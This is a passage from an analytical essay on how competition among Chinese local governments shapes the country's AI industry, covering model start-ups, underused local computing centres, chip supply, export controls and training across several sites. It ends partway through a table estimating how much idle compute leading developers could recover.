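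This is strong evidence that cheap entry can fragment an industry, but less direct evidence about rivalry among cities, because the central government set the goal and the model doesn't separate central from local support. The fragmentation was expensive, but it didn't stop China from becoming the world's largest shipbuilder.

Local favouritism is easier to isolate in the car market. *Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare* (Barwick, Cao and Li, 2021) compares new car registrations from 2009 to 2011 in neighbouring counties on either side of a provincial border, where buyers have similar incomes, tastes and roads. Cars made by a province's state companies sold much better on the home side of the border, as did cars made by its joint ventures with foreign companies, though to a lesser degree.

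A survey of buyers and further tests pointed to local subsidies and other favours as the main cause. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the protection cost consumers 21.9 billion yuan, equal to 41 percent of the subsidies, by leading them to buy cars they would not otherwise have chosen. The study covers only three years and doesn't measure how long weak carmakers survived as a result. Still, a company with protected sales at home has less need to improve or merge.

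### Electric cars and a chip factory that never opened

Electric cars are the hardest example for critics of local rivalry to explain. Cities across China backed carmakers in the 2010s, and hundreds of companies registered to make electric vehicles. Some of them became among the strongest in the world. BYD, which had substantial support from its home city of Shenzhen, sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025.

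One of the successes was the rescue of the carmaker Nio, which was close to running out of money in 2020 after losing more than 11 billion yuan the year before. State investors led by the city of Hefei agreed to put 7 billion yuan into Nio's Chinese business, which moved its headquarters to the city. Nio recovered, and Hefei's investors soon sold part of their stake at a large profit. At the time, it would have been hard to tell whether Hefei was propping up a failing company or making a shrewd investment.

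Neta received similar help but failed. It built cars in three provinces, with backing from local state investors in Tongxiang, Yichun and Nanning. Its sales peaked at about 152,000 in 2022, and its parent company entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. That year the consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands selling electric and plug-in hybrid cars in China and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. It predicted that consolidation would be slow because local governments would support weak brands to protect jobs and suppliers.

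An industry can therefore have many entrants and strong leaders, and competition may even have made the leaders stronger. But failed firms are a bigger problem for frontier AI than they were for the car industry, because advanced AI chips are harder to replace than steel, batteries and motors. China could make more of those as demand grew, so a car built by Neta didn't prevent BYD from building another.

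The chip industry was short of experienced engineers. Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), founded in Wuhan in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan in making advanced chips. A district government held a tenth of the shares, and a private company held the rest but put in none of the capital it had promised. Some of the founders had no background in semiconductors. The district still gave the project money and land, and HSMC hired a former research chief of the leading Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to run it.

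By July 2020 the district government had admitted that the project was short of money. HSMC dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021 without having made a commercial chip. One of the founders had meanwhile helped start a similar company in the city of Jinan, which also failed. Together the two companies had hired more than a hundred engineers and managers from TSMC, according to the business newspaper Nikkei Asia. Wuhan erred mainly in selecting the company, because officials did not find out who they were dealing with. Competition among cities gave the founder a second chance, which would be useful for a capable founder whom others had misjudged but was harmful here.

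### Whether weak model developers leave the race

Like chipmaking, frontier AI has large fixed costs, which a developer must pay however few customers it has. Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was 312 million yuan, and it spent seven times that on research. If two developers each serve half of the market, the country pays for most of that research twice. Experienced researchers are also scarce, so a city that keeps a weak developer in business may prevent a good team from joining a stronger one.

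In other respects, a model developer is easier for a city to stop supporting. Zhipu employed fewer than a thousand people in mid-2025, far fewer than a large car plant, so closing such a company would eliminate far fewer local jobs. Its customers can easily switch to another city's model. Most importantly, a company can stop training its own large models without closing. It can download a better model, adapt it for its customers and keep most of its staff, so the city keeps its company while the country stops paying for another attempt to build a frontier model.

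This has already happened at two of the best-known start-ups. Chinese media used to call six of the country's model developers the "six tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. In January 2025 Lee Kai-fu, the founder of 01.AI, said the company would no longer train very large models. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and the company turned to business software that could run on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's.

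Baichuan is a better test of local investment. In July 2024 it raised 5 billion yuan from investors including Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and state funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The three cities' backing did not keep it competing to build the best general model. Within a year it had cut back its other businesses to concentrate on medicine, and it built the medical model it released in August 2025 on one of Alibaba's openly released Qwen models.

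Two of the six tigers dropped out within about two years of their founding, whereas weak carmakers have survived for decades. This speed supports the prediction that an open national market will push out weak models even when local governments have soft budgets. The main pressure came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose free models made it pointless to spend heavily on a worse one.

It is harder to tell what has happened to the hundreds of smaller models on file with regulators, because a company that only adapted someone else's model can abandon its version quietly and at little cost.

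StepFun, one of the surviving start-ups, had revenue of almost 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion in 2026, a small fraction of the money it raised this year. If private investors stop funding it or Zhipu, several cities will have to decide whether to invest more. They have not yet had to make that choice with a leading developer, because private money has been plentiful whenever local money ran short.

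## Local computing centres and how much they are used

China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to 赛格大道. Local governments sponsor, subsidise or part-own many of them. A half-empty data centre leaves a city with a building, loans and ageing chips, whereas the city can write off its shares in a failed model developer. Because local governments have soft budgets, the theory of market-preserving federalism predicts that they will build too many centres and keep them open.

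The centres are part of a fast-growing national stock of chips. China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to industry ministry figures in Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). It was about 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). These totals add up the theoretical top speeds of all installed chips, so they include chips that nobody uses. They also depend on the type of arithmetic, since many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

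### From a target to a tenant

Officials usually plan a computing centre around the figures their superiors judge them on. In July, for example, work began on a 5.1bn-yuan centre in Qingyang, in the north-western province of Gansu. Its first phase has 8,860 racks, designed for 100,000 chips. That month Jinan, the capital of Shandong, planned its own computing network to the same 100,000-chip standard.

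Money for a centre often comes through a company the local government owns. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (心智观察所, 2026), a commentary on idle computing capacity, describes how the company can register the centre as digital infrastructure, enter it on its balance sheet and get bank credit. 赛格大道 adds that many of these companies are already deep in debt. Some projects fail at the financing stage. Work at a centre in Guangzhou stopped early this year after a company involved ran out of cash and its shareholders had not paid in their capital.

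The owner then has to buy chips, and the brand largely determines who will rent them. According to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, an opinion article in Yicai (Guo, 2026), centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are fully booked, while most of those with lesser Chinese brands stand idle. An official who has promised a certain number of petaflops can reach it with any brand, but customers also care whether their software will run on the chips.

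Lichuan's 150-petaflop centre in the mountains of Hubei was more than 80 percent full within three months of going online, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute. Xinhua reported a similar figure this August. The centre installed Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlytek, in 2024 and added DeepSeek's models in February 2025, so customers could use a working model instead of renting bare chips. Its customers include local government, tourism businesses and a satellite company that built a receiving station nearby.

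A centre with about 1,000 chips in an unnamed western city did much worse. 心智观察所, citing the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that equipment filled less than half of its racks and that the installed servers were in use less than 30 percent of the time. Customers therefore used less than 15 percent of the capacity the centre had room for, while it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. An official judged on how many petaflops a centre has might still prefer it to Lichuan's, which probably has only a few hundred chips.

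Lichuan is unlikely to be typical, since CAICT chose it as a model case for 2025. Overall, the institute judges that use varies widely, and that centres led by local governments and state companies have the most room to improve. It advises local governments to avoid rushing in together and duplicating low-grade projects.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

The central government has tried to settle where data centres should go. In 2022 the national planning commission launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme with eight national hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Four hubs cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu–Chongqing, which have many users. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have cheap power, cool weather or both. Work that needs an instant response should stay near users, while storage, model training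 and other less urgent work can move west.

Electricity can be much cheaper in western China. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that some solar projects there sell power for 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. The hubs held more than 80 percent of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to another CAICT study reported by Xinhua. That share overstates the success of central planning, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, where companies would have built anyway.

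Guo compares each region's share of AI capacity with estimates of its share of demand:

| Region | Share of capacity, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

The programme was meant to give the west more capacity than it needs, so the gap Guo treats as an imbalance is a problem only if eastern customers don't use the surplus.

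Places that the central government had not chosen as national hubs also built centres. Shaanxi, a north-western province with cheap electricity, used local subsidies to build 22 large data centres and three big-data parks. The Strategist attributes this to the province's hope of becoming a hub later. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, has only provincial hub status. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that it subsidises computing and electricity and has already invested more than half of its two-billion-yuan industrial fund, mainly in power and computing infrastructure.

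Towns and counties are also planning computing centres. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan by Shatian, a town in the Guangdong city of Dongguan, to spend 100 billion yuan on a data and computing park on a barren island by 2030. Guangdong's national cluster is in Shaoguan, at the other end of the province. Shatian's park is still only a plan, and the town may not spend the money it has announced.

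A computing centre in a county isn't always subscale. Jiashan county, on Shanghai's border, differs from Shatian in that it lies inside one of the ten national clusters and has already opened the first phase of a five-billion-yuan centre. This phase has a capacity of 15,000 petaflops (15 exaflops), a hundred times Lichuan's nominal capacity, and the county plans to double it. CAICT's rule of thumb is that pretraining a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips with at least one exaflop of capacity. Jiashan's centre could meet that standard if its chips are good enough and well connected.

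Local governments could ignore the hub map because it mainly gave the chosen places recognition and didn't stop others from building. The central government has since tightened the rules. According to The Strategist, data centres must be at least 60 percent utilised, and cities where utilisation of existing centres is below 50 percent may not add large new ones. These rules discourage waste, but they also give local governments a reason to fill racks with equipment whether or not anyone needs it.

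### Computing vouchers

Vouchers are supposed to bring customers to the centres. Their terms vary a good deal:

- Chengdu's January 2023 policy allowed up to 10 million yuan of vouchers a year, for use at the city's supercomputing centre and its AI computing centre.
- Hangzhou's July 2024 policy allows up to 250 million yuan a year, mainly for small and medium-sized companies.
- Shenzhen's December 2024 policy allows up to 500 million yuan a year in "training vouchers". They cover up to half of a rental contract, with a limit of 10 million yuan.

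An essay in American Affairs puts Hangzhou's total at 10 billion yuan over four years. The city's own ceiling comes to 1 billion yuan, so the essay's figure is probably ten times too high.

Even the larger schemes pay for a modest amount of computing. If Hangzhou spent its full 250 million yuan covering 60 percent of each bill, it would support about 417 million yuan of rentals. Assuming a chip rents for 10 yuan an hour, that would cover about 4,800 chips for a year. This is a little more than twice the number of chips in the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, but many companies would share them.

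The effect on idle capacity depends on where a company can spend the voucher. Chengdu's original scheme sent customers to two local centres, even if a centre elsewhere had better chips. If every city did this, each could raise the use of its own centre, but it would be harder for any centre to attract enough customers to grow. Shenzhen's approach is more useful because its computing platform lets companies rent from other regions. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes a start-up that grew out of a Hong Kong university and used the platform to train a large model on chips in Guizhou.

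The Strategist argues that vouchers have worked against the national programme, because Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer western cities such as Kunming, which keeps demand in the east. But Chengdu is in the west, which suggests that the divide is more between rich and poor cities than between east and west.

### Three measures of use

Published figures for how much of China's computing capacity is in use range from 20 to more than 70 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a centre has room for 10,000 chips but has installed only 7,000. Customers pay for 60 percent of the available hours, and the chips average 40 percent of their theoretical speed while in use. The centre's usage could then be reported as 70, 60 or 40 percent, depending on the measure.

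| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filled racks | 7,000 of 10,000 places | 70% |
| Paid chip-hours | 4,200 of 7,000 installed chips, on average | 60% |
| Output compared with the theoretical maximum | 60% × 40% | 24% |

All three results describe the same centre. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, makes a similar distinction in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), pointing out that a chip can be in a rack and assigned to a customer without being used steadily.

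Xinhua reports the industry ministry's "overall utilization rate" for all computing facilities as 71.4 percent in mid-2026, but doesn't define it. The rate probably measures the share of racks that are filled, which is the measure the planning commission used when it approved the hubs and required at least 65 percent. As a measure of how heavily the machines are used, 71.4 percent would be implausibly high, because the figure also covers ordinary data centres, and Guo puts the use of companies' general-purpose centres at only 10 to 15 percent. The figure is reasonable evidence that most of the space is full, but it doesn't show whether anyone is using the chips.

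According to 赛格大道, CAICT counted about 3.8 billion available AI chip-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. CAICT's reports of November 2025 and April 2026 on AI computing don't contain these figures, so it is hard to tell which chips they cover. The total corresponds to about 434,000 chips available all year (8,760 hours each). That can't be all of China's AI chips, because the country bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerator chips in 2024 alone, according to market research that CAICT cites in its 2025 report.

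Guo nevertheless presents 36.8 percent as the rate for the whole country and concludes that more than 60 percent of its AI capacity is idle. If the missing chips include many that Alibaba, ByteDance and other large companies run for themselves, the true national rate is probably higher. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers are idle. Guo's comparison with North America, where only 1 percent of data centre space is vacant, is also misleading because it compares unused chip-hours with empty floor space.

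The research institute of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, estimates that AI centres use about 30 percent of their computing power on average. 赛格大道 and 心智观察所 repeat the estimate without giving a method, while Guo calls it the average utilisation of graphics chips in 2025. If the estimate compares the chips' actual output with their theoretical maximum, it doesn't mean that 70 percent of the chips are idle. CAICT considers 40 to 50 percent a good result on that measure for a cluster training a model, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If Inspur instead measured the share of hours that chips were in use, 30 percent would be much worse.

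A J.P. Morgan report estimates that as many as 80 percent of Chinese data centres may be idle. 心智观察所 rejects this as a figure for AI because it mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres.

The strongest challenge to the view that China's data centres are empty comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which calls it a lazy assumption. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators and put their combined capacity at more than 24 gigawatts. They estimate that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of that share. They agree, however, that vacancy is high and that operators compete heavily on price.

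Everlyn and colleagues measured buildings and power, which can show who occupies the space but not how heavily the chips are used. A centre as small as Lichuan's would also make little difference to a total of 24 gigawatts. Hundreds of small local centres could therefore be poorly used without contradicting these findings, provided those centres hold a limited share of the chips.

In Guo's breakdown by owner, state telecoms companies have 28 percent of the market, public cloud companies 25 percent and specialist computing companies 22 percent, which leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments. Guo estimates that most state-owned and western centres with thousands of chips use 25 to 45 percent of their capacity. If market shares roughly match capacity, and local platforms leave 65 percent of their capacity unused, their idle chips would amount to about a sixth of the national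 total. This rough estimate is far below the 60 percent or more that Guo's headline figure implies.

### Why the chips stand idle

Some of the idleness would occur in any rapid expansion, because new centres take time to fill. China's capacity was growing by 146 percent a year, so nearly 60 percent of what it had in September was less than a year old. At one western AI park, equipment occupied less than 20 percent of the racks in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips.

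Of the causes of low use, weak local demand is the one that local rivalry explains best. Guo compares many local governments to property developers who put up a building and wait for tenants. In Wuxi, a prosperous city near Shanghai, a municipal platform pooled 3,555 petaflops from 20 computing centres, but CAICT reports only 17 customer companies, with contracts worth about 24 million yuan. A poor county without Wuxi's many factories and technology companies would probably find customers even harder to attract. Officials may build before they have customers because a neighbouring city could open its centre first, whereas a private investor would probably have waited for orders.

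Officials also misjudged what kind of computing companies would need. Many planned their centres in 2023 and 2024, when they expected companies to train their own large models. After DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could use, more companies wanted to adapt or run an existing model. CAICT expects training's share of demand to fall from over 70 percent to under 30 percent. Private companies could have made this mistake too, but rivalry encouraged many places to make it at once.

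**Distance** matters less than critics often suggest. Guo notes that data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between Shanghai and some other regions, which is too slow for tasks such as controlling a self-driving car. But data can generally travel between the main hubs within about 20 milliseconds, which is under CAICT's guideline of around 50 for text chat. The user's location matters even less for model training. Central planners chose most of the remote sites, so local rivalry explains the distance mainly where places outside the hubs also built large centres.

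**Incompatible chips** have more to do with American export controls and Beijing's push for self-reliance than with local rivalry. Chinese chips differ in design and software, so engineers often have to adapt a model again for each brand, according to the developer Zhipu, cited in *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”* (Lü, 2026). *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) also names software compatibility as a reason less advanced capacity is underused while advanced chips are scarce. Rivalry makes the problem worse when neighbouring cities buy from different suppliers, because a customer who outgrows one centre can't easily expand into the next.

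**Poor networking** can waste chips within a centre or keep customers from combining several centres. 心智观察所 warns that 1,000 chips with slow links may accomplish less than 200 well-tuned ones. Poor networking within a centre comes mostly from inexperience and from buying chips without enough money or expertise for the rest of the system. The obstacles between centres include cables and separate software, prices and billing systems. Rivalry plausibly contributes to those differences, which Beijing hopes to overcome with a national computing network. The links themselves can work well, as when China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres with more than 95 percent of the performance of a single cluster.

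Small size limits the work a centre can do, but small centres are not always the least used. According to Guo, the best centres with thousands of chips reach 60 to 85 percent use, compared with 25 to 40 percent for servers in clusters of 10,000 or more. CAICT considers centres of around 100 petaflops adequate for running models and for training or adapting small ones. Rivalry helps to explain why there are so many small centres, since each city wants its own, but a city that can't fill a small centre probably couldn't have filled a large one either.

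Pricing adds to the waste. Zheng says centres don't charge less off-peak, so customers crowd into peak hours and leave chips idle at other times. Lower off-peak prices could fix that without closing any centres.

Guo also claims that China is about 17 percent short of high-end AI capacity, based on demand of 2,576.5 exaflops this year. According to Zhao (2026), in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*, Inspur and the research firm IDC published that number as a forecast of China's total capacity in 2026, not of demand. The ministry's September total was already higher than the forecast. The calculation is therefore poor evidence that good chips are scarce, though better evidence exists.

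### The disagreement over Guizhou

Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, is the best-known test of whether the western centres are useful. American Affairs credits central planning with making it one of the inland provinces that specialise usefully. The Strategist considers it the clearest case of overinvestment, saying that Guizhou has made no profit from its data centres despite large subsidies, has corruption problems in its big-data industry and ranks only 22nd among the provinces by economic output because of its debts.

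The ranking is weak evidence against the data centres. Guizhou already ranked about 26th in the early 2010s, before most of them opened, and much of its debt paid for roads, bridges and other public works. The lack of profit is a more serious criticism, but The Strategist gives no financial accounts to support it and doesn't separate the province's own projects from those of private tenants.

American Affairs gives the central government too much credit for Guizhou's data centre industry. Guizhou was already trying to attract data centres in 2013 and 2014, years before it became a national hub, and both Huawei and Apple's Chinese partner set up there. The province developed this speciality largely by itself, and the central government later built it into a national plan. This is one of the better examples of local experimentation, but it was mostly about storing data. CAICT says Guizhou's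 main hub centre, in Gui'an, has 50 petabytes of storage but only 116 petaflops of AI capacity, less than Lichuan's. It says the area is now trying to move from storage to AI.

Guizhou's centres can be useful even if they are unprofitable. A Shenzhen start-up that rents chips there benefits from the low price, while Guizhou bears any loss. This could help China's AI industry at the expense of Guizhou's taxpayers. Figures for paid chip-hours and rental prices in the province would do more to settle the argument than its economic ranking or its number of data centres.

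Inner Mongolia is stronger evidence that western specialisation can serve large AI companies. It has cheap power and is much closer to Beijing. 赛格大道 reports that the city of Ulanqab had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity online in 2025, and 12.5 gigawatts in operation or planned by June 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are among the companies moving to Ulanqab and similar western cities. However, Zheng and Mou (2026), in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, report that Hohhot, the regional capital, still needs to use its computing capacity more fully, even though it has some of the cheapest data centre power in China.

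## Whether scattered computing power holds back the leading developers

If local governments had built no computing centres, some of their chips would have gone to companies such as ByteDance or DeepSeek, some to other customers, and factories might never have made the rest. How much the leading developers lose to local centres depends on how many advanced chips China has, who holds them, and what else stops developers from getting more.

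### How much compute China has

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) with the same theoretical speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents early this year, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Origin of the chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
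|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A colleague at ChinaTalk who hadn't seen this count estimated how much compute China's AI companies need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Both methods involve a lot of guesswork, so the agreement may be partly luck.

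Excluding the rented chips, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were inside China. Official figures are compatible with this. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an earlier official total in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop. If the industry ministry still uses that measure, the 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 equal about 1.6 million H100s, and the 2,592 exaflops this September equal about 2.6 million.

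Even the higher number is small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Five American companies owned more than 70 percent. Google alone had about five million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

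### Who holds the chips

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of China's chips by company, but the big technology companies clearly have a large share. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data centre capacity, and state telecoms companies own about a third, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Those shares measure electrical power rather than chips, and they may overlap because ByteDance rents nearly all of its space.

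Spending is a better guide to who is buying chips now. 赛格大道 forecasts that ByteDance will invest at least 300 billion yuan this year, Alibaba more than 200 billion and Tencent about 180 billion, much of it for computing. No city's voucher scheme or computing centre comes close to these sums. According to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026), in October the three companies had more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards on order, worth over $35 billion at list price, but Nvidia could not guarantee delivery.

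Everlyn and colleagues put China's data centre capacity at 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That is more than 40 percent of the US capacity, but China has a much smaller fraction of US AI compute. Local governments mainly contribute land, buildings and electricity, none of which is in short supply, so building fewer of these centres would help a leading developer only where it freed chips.

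Most chips in local centres are probably Chinese. Tao reports that new guidelines require government-supported data centres to use only domestic chips and to replace foreign ones in unfinished projects. Some local centres have still planned to use Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found over $3 billion of Chinese projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips (AsiaOne, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, 2026). The buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments.

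These projects are the best evidence that local governments compete with leading developers for the same chips. But the $3 billion includes buildings, power systems and projects that may never open. If half of it were spent on chips at $30,000 each, that would buy about 50,000, and local governments would own only some of them.

### The largest sites

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres in Horinger, on the edge of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), by two writers at the research group Epoch AI, estimates its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the buildings to work out how much heat the computers give off, and so how much power they use. They used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside.

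Cottier and Bye concluded that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these provide about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one in Ulanqab and another Huawei site in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui.

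Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of compute, about 14 times as much as Horinger. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Scattering explains only part of this gap. By the end of March, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Horinger used about 11 percent of them. Even in a single building, all 907,000 would have had only about 60 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. Some of the chips outside Horinger are in local centres, but many belong to companies and telecoms operators that would have bought them whatever the cities did.

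A large data centre is also not necessarily one training cluster. Horinger probably serves many customers, so no developer is likely to have all of it. The largest reported cluster of Chinese chips used for a single model belongs to Meituan, a food delivery company. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the company's claim to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 domestic chips.

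### Export controls and chips rented abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia then sold weaker versions there until the US government restricted those too. In January 2026 the government agreed to consider, case by case, licences for the H200, a stronger successor to the H100. One condition, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps shipments of any product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

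Chinese developers have worked around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Tencent, for instance, signed a five-year, $7 billion lease with the American company Oracle for about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia, according to *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). If these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the lease gives Tencent three times as much compute as the whole Horinger site.

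Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to people in the industry at a Shanghai conference in July and concluded that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips they access through offshore partners (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in Southeast Asia.

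If rented chips abroad are in the same building, the delay in sending data to and from China makes little difference to a large training run, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another. ChinaTalk cites this delay as a reason to doubt that rented chips are much use for such runs, but China's rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Renting computing power abroad has recently become much harder. Nvidia now requires its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers (Downing 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The US Commerce Department went further on 16 November, issuing a rule that will require suppliers to obtain a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China and whose computing power exceeds a threshold (Stan 2026, *US curbs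 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The threshold is 12 million units, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from when the rule takes effect to obtain a licence.

Later in November, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had arranged to rent chips from Megaspeed. An internal Megaspeed record shows an Apex order for 440 Blackwell systems worth $1.52 billion, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026). Alibaba denies that Apex broke any export rules.

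Local governments have no influence over any of this. If Chinese companies lost access to even a tenth of the million H100-equivalents they rent because of the new rule, the loss would exceed Horinger's computing capacity.

### Chinese chips and their software

Domestic factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI, in a report on Huawei's plans, estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 23 million. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100.

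The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies make little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. Half of this year's Ascend chips are a version with slower memory, designed for processing users' prompts rather than for training. In September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

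This severe shortage supports the critics of local rivalry, because when Huawei can't make enough chips, each one that goes to a county is one that another buyer can't have. Their argument also applies to the unpopular brands of chips that sit idle in many local centres. 赛格大道 reports that Huawei gets about 43 percent of China's limited capacity for making advanced chips and Cambricon, another designer, gets about 11 percent. More than a dozen other companies share the rest. If cities had not bought the weaker brands, the factories could have made more of Huawei's Ascend chips.

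But the memory shortage limits how much this would have helped, because extra processors are of little use for training without fast memory. Local orders may also have helped Chinese chip designers survive while the leading developers preferred Nvidia, so there could be fewer good Chinese chips today if cities had never bought the early ones.

Software is a separate obstacle. Most AI engineers have learned CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models. Graylin found that using domestic chips also takes up engineers' time, since they have to adapt each model.

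These problems are shrinking. If Meituan's description of its model is accurate, a determined developer can train on domestic chips at scale. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek now plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of that chip, a version with faster memory. Ascend chips that a frontier developer would have refused two years ago are therefore becoming worth having.

### Training one model at several sites

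Perhaps the leading developers could simply use the local centres together. The difficulty is the amount of data that has to move between them.

The simplest way to train a model across several sites is to give each site a full copy and train it on different text. After every step, the sites average their updates to the model so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the sites must exchange about two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If the calculation takes 20 seconds, the chips are idle almost 90 percent of the time. The exchange is far quicker inside a single cluster because thousands of fast links carry parts of the data at once.

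One solution is to build much better connections between data centres. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own chips and network. China Unicom's trial over 300 kilometres, which lost less than 5 percent of performance, suggests that Chinese operators can do this too, at least between a few well-equipped sites.

Another solution is to exchange data less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. At that rate, the sites in the example would spend less than 2 percent of their time waiting. But the test used models with at most 400 million parameters. The start-up Prime Intellect later used a version of the method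 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents, though that model was still far from the frontier.

Neither solution suits hundreds of small local centres well. When sites exchange results at fixed intervals, the fastest has to wait for the slowest, so mixing chips of different brands leaves the faster ones idle some of the time. Engineers also have to make the software behave identically on every brand and deal with breakdowns at every site. A developer would also have to persuade each owner to reserve its chips for the same few months. Small centres are better suited to experiments and reinforcement learning.

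### How much compute could be recovered

A rough estimate of what leading developers lose to idle local chips comes from multiplying four numbers:

*recoverable compute = compute inside China × share in local centres × share idle × share fit for frontier training*

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute inside China (H100-equivalents) | 1.8 million | 2.6 million | 3.0 million |
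| Share in local centres | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Share idle | 55% | 65% | 75% |
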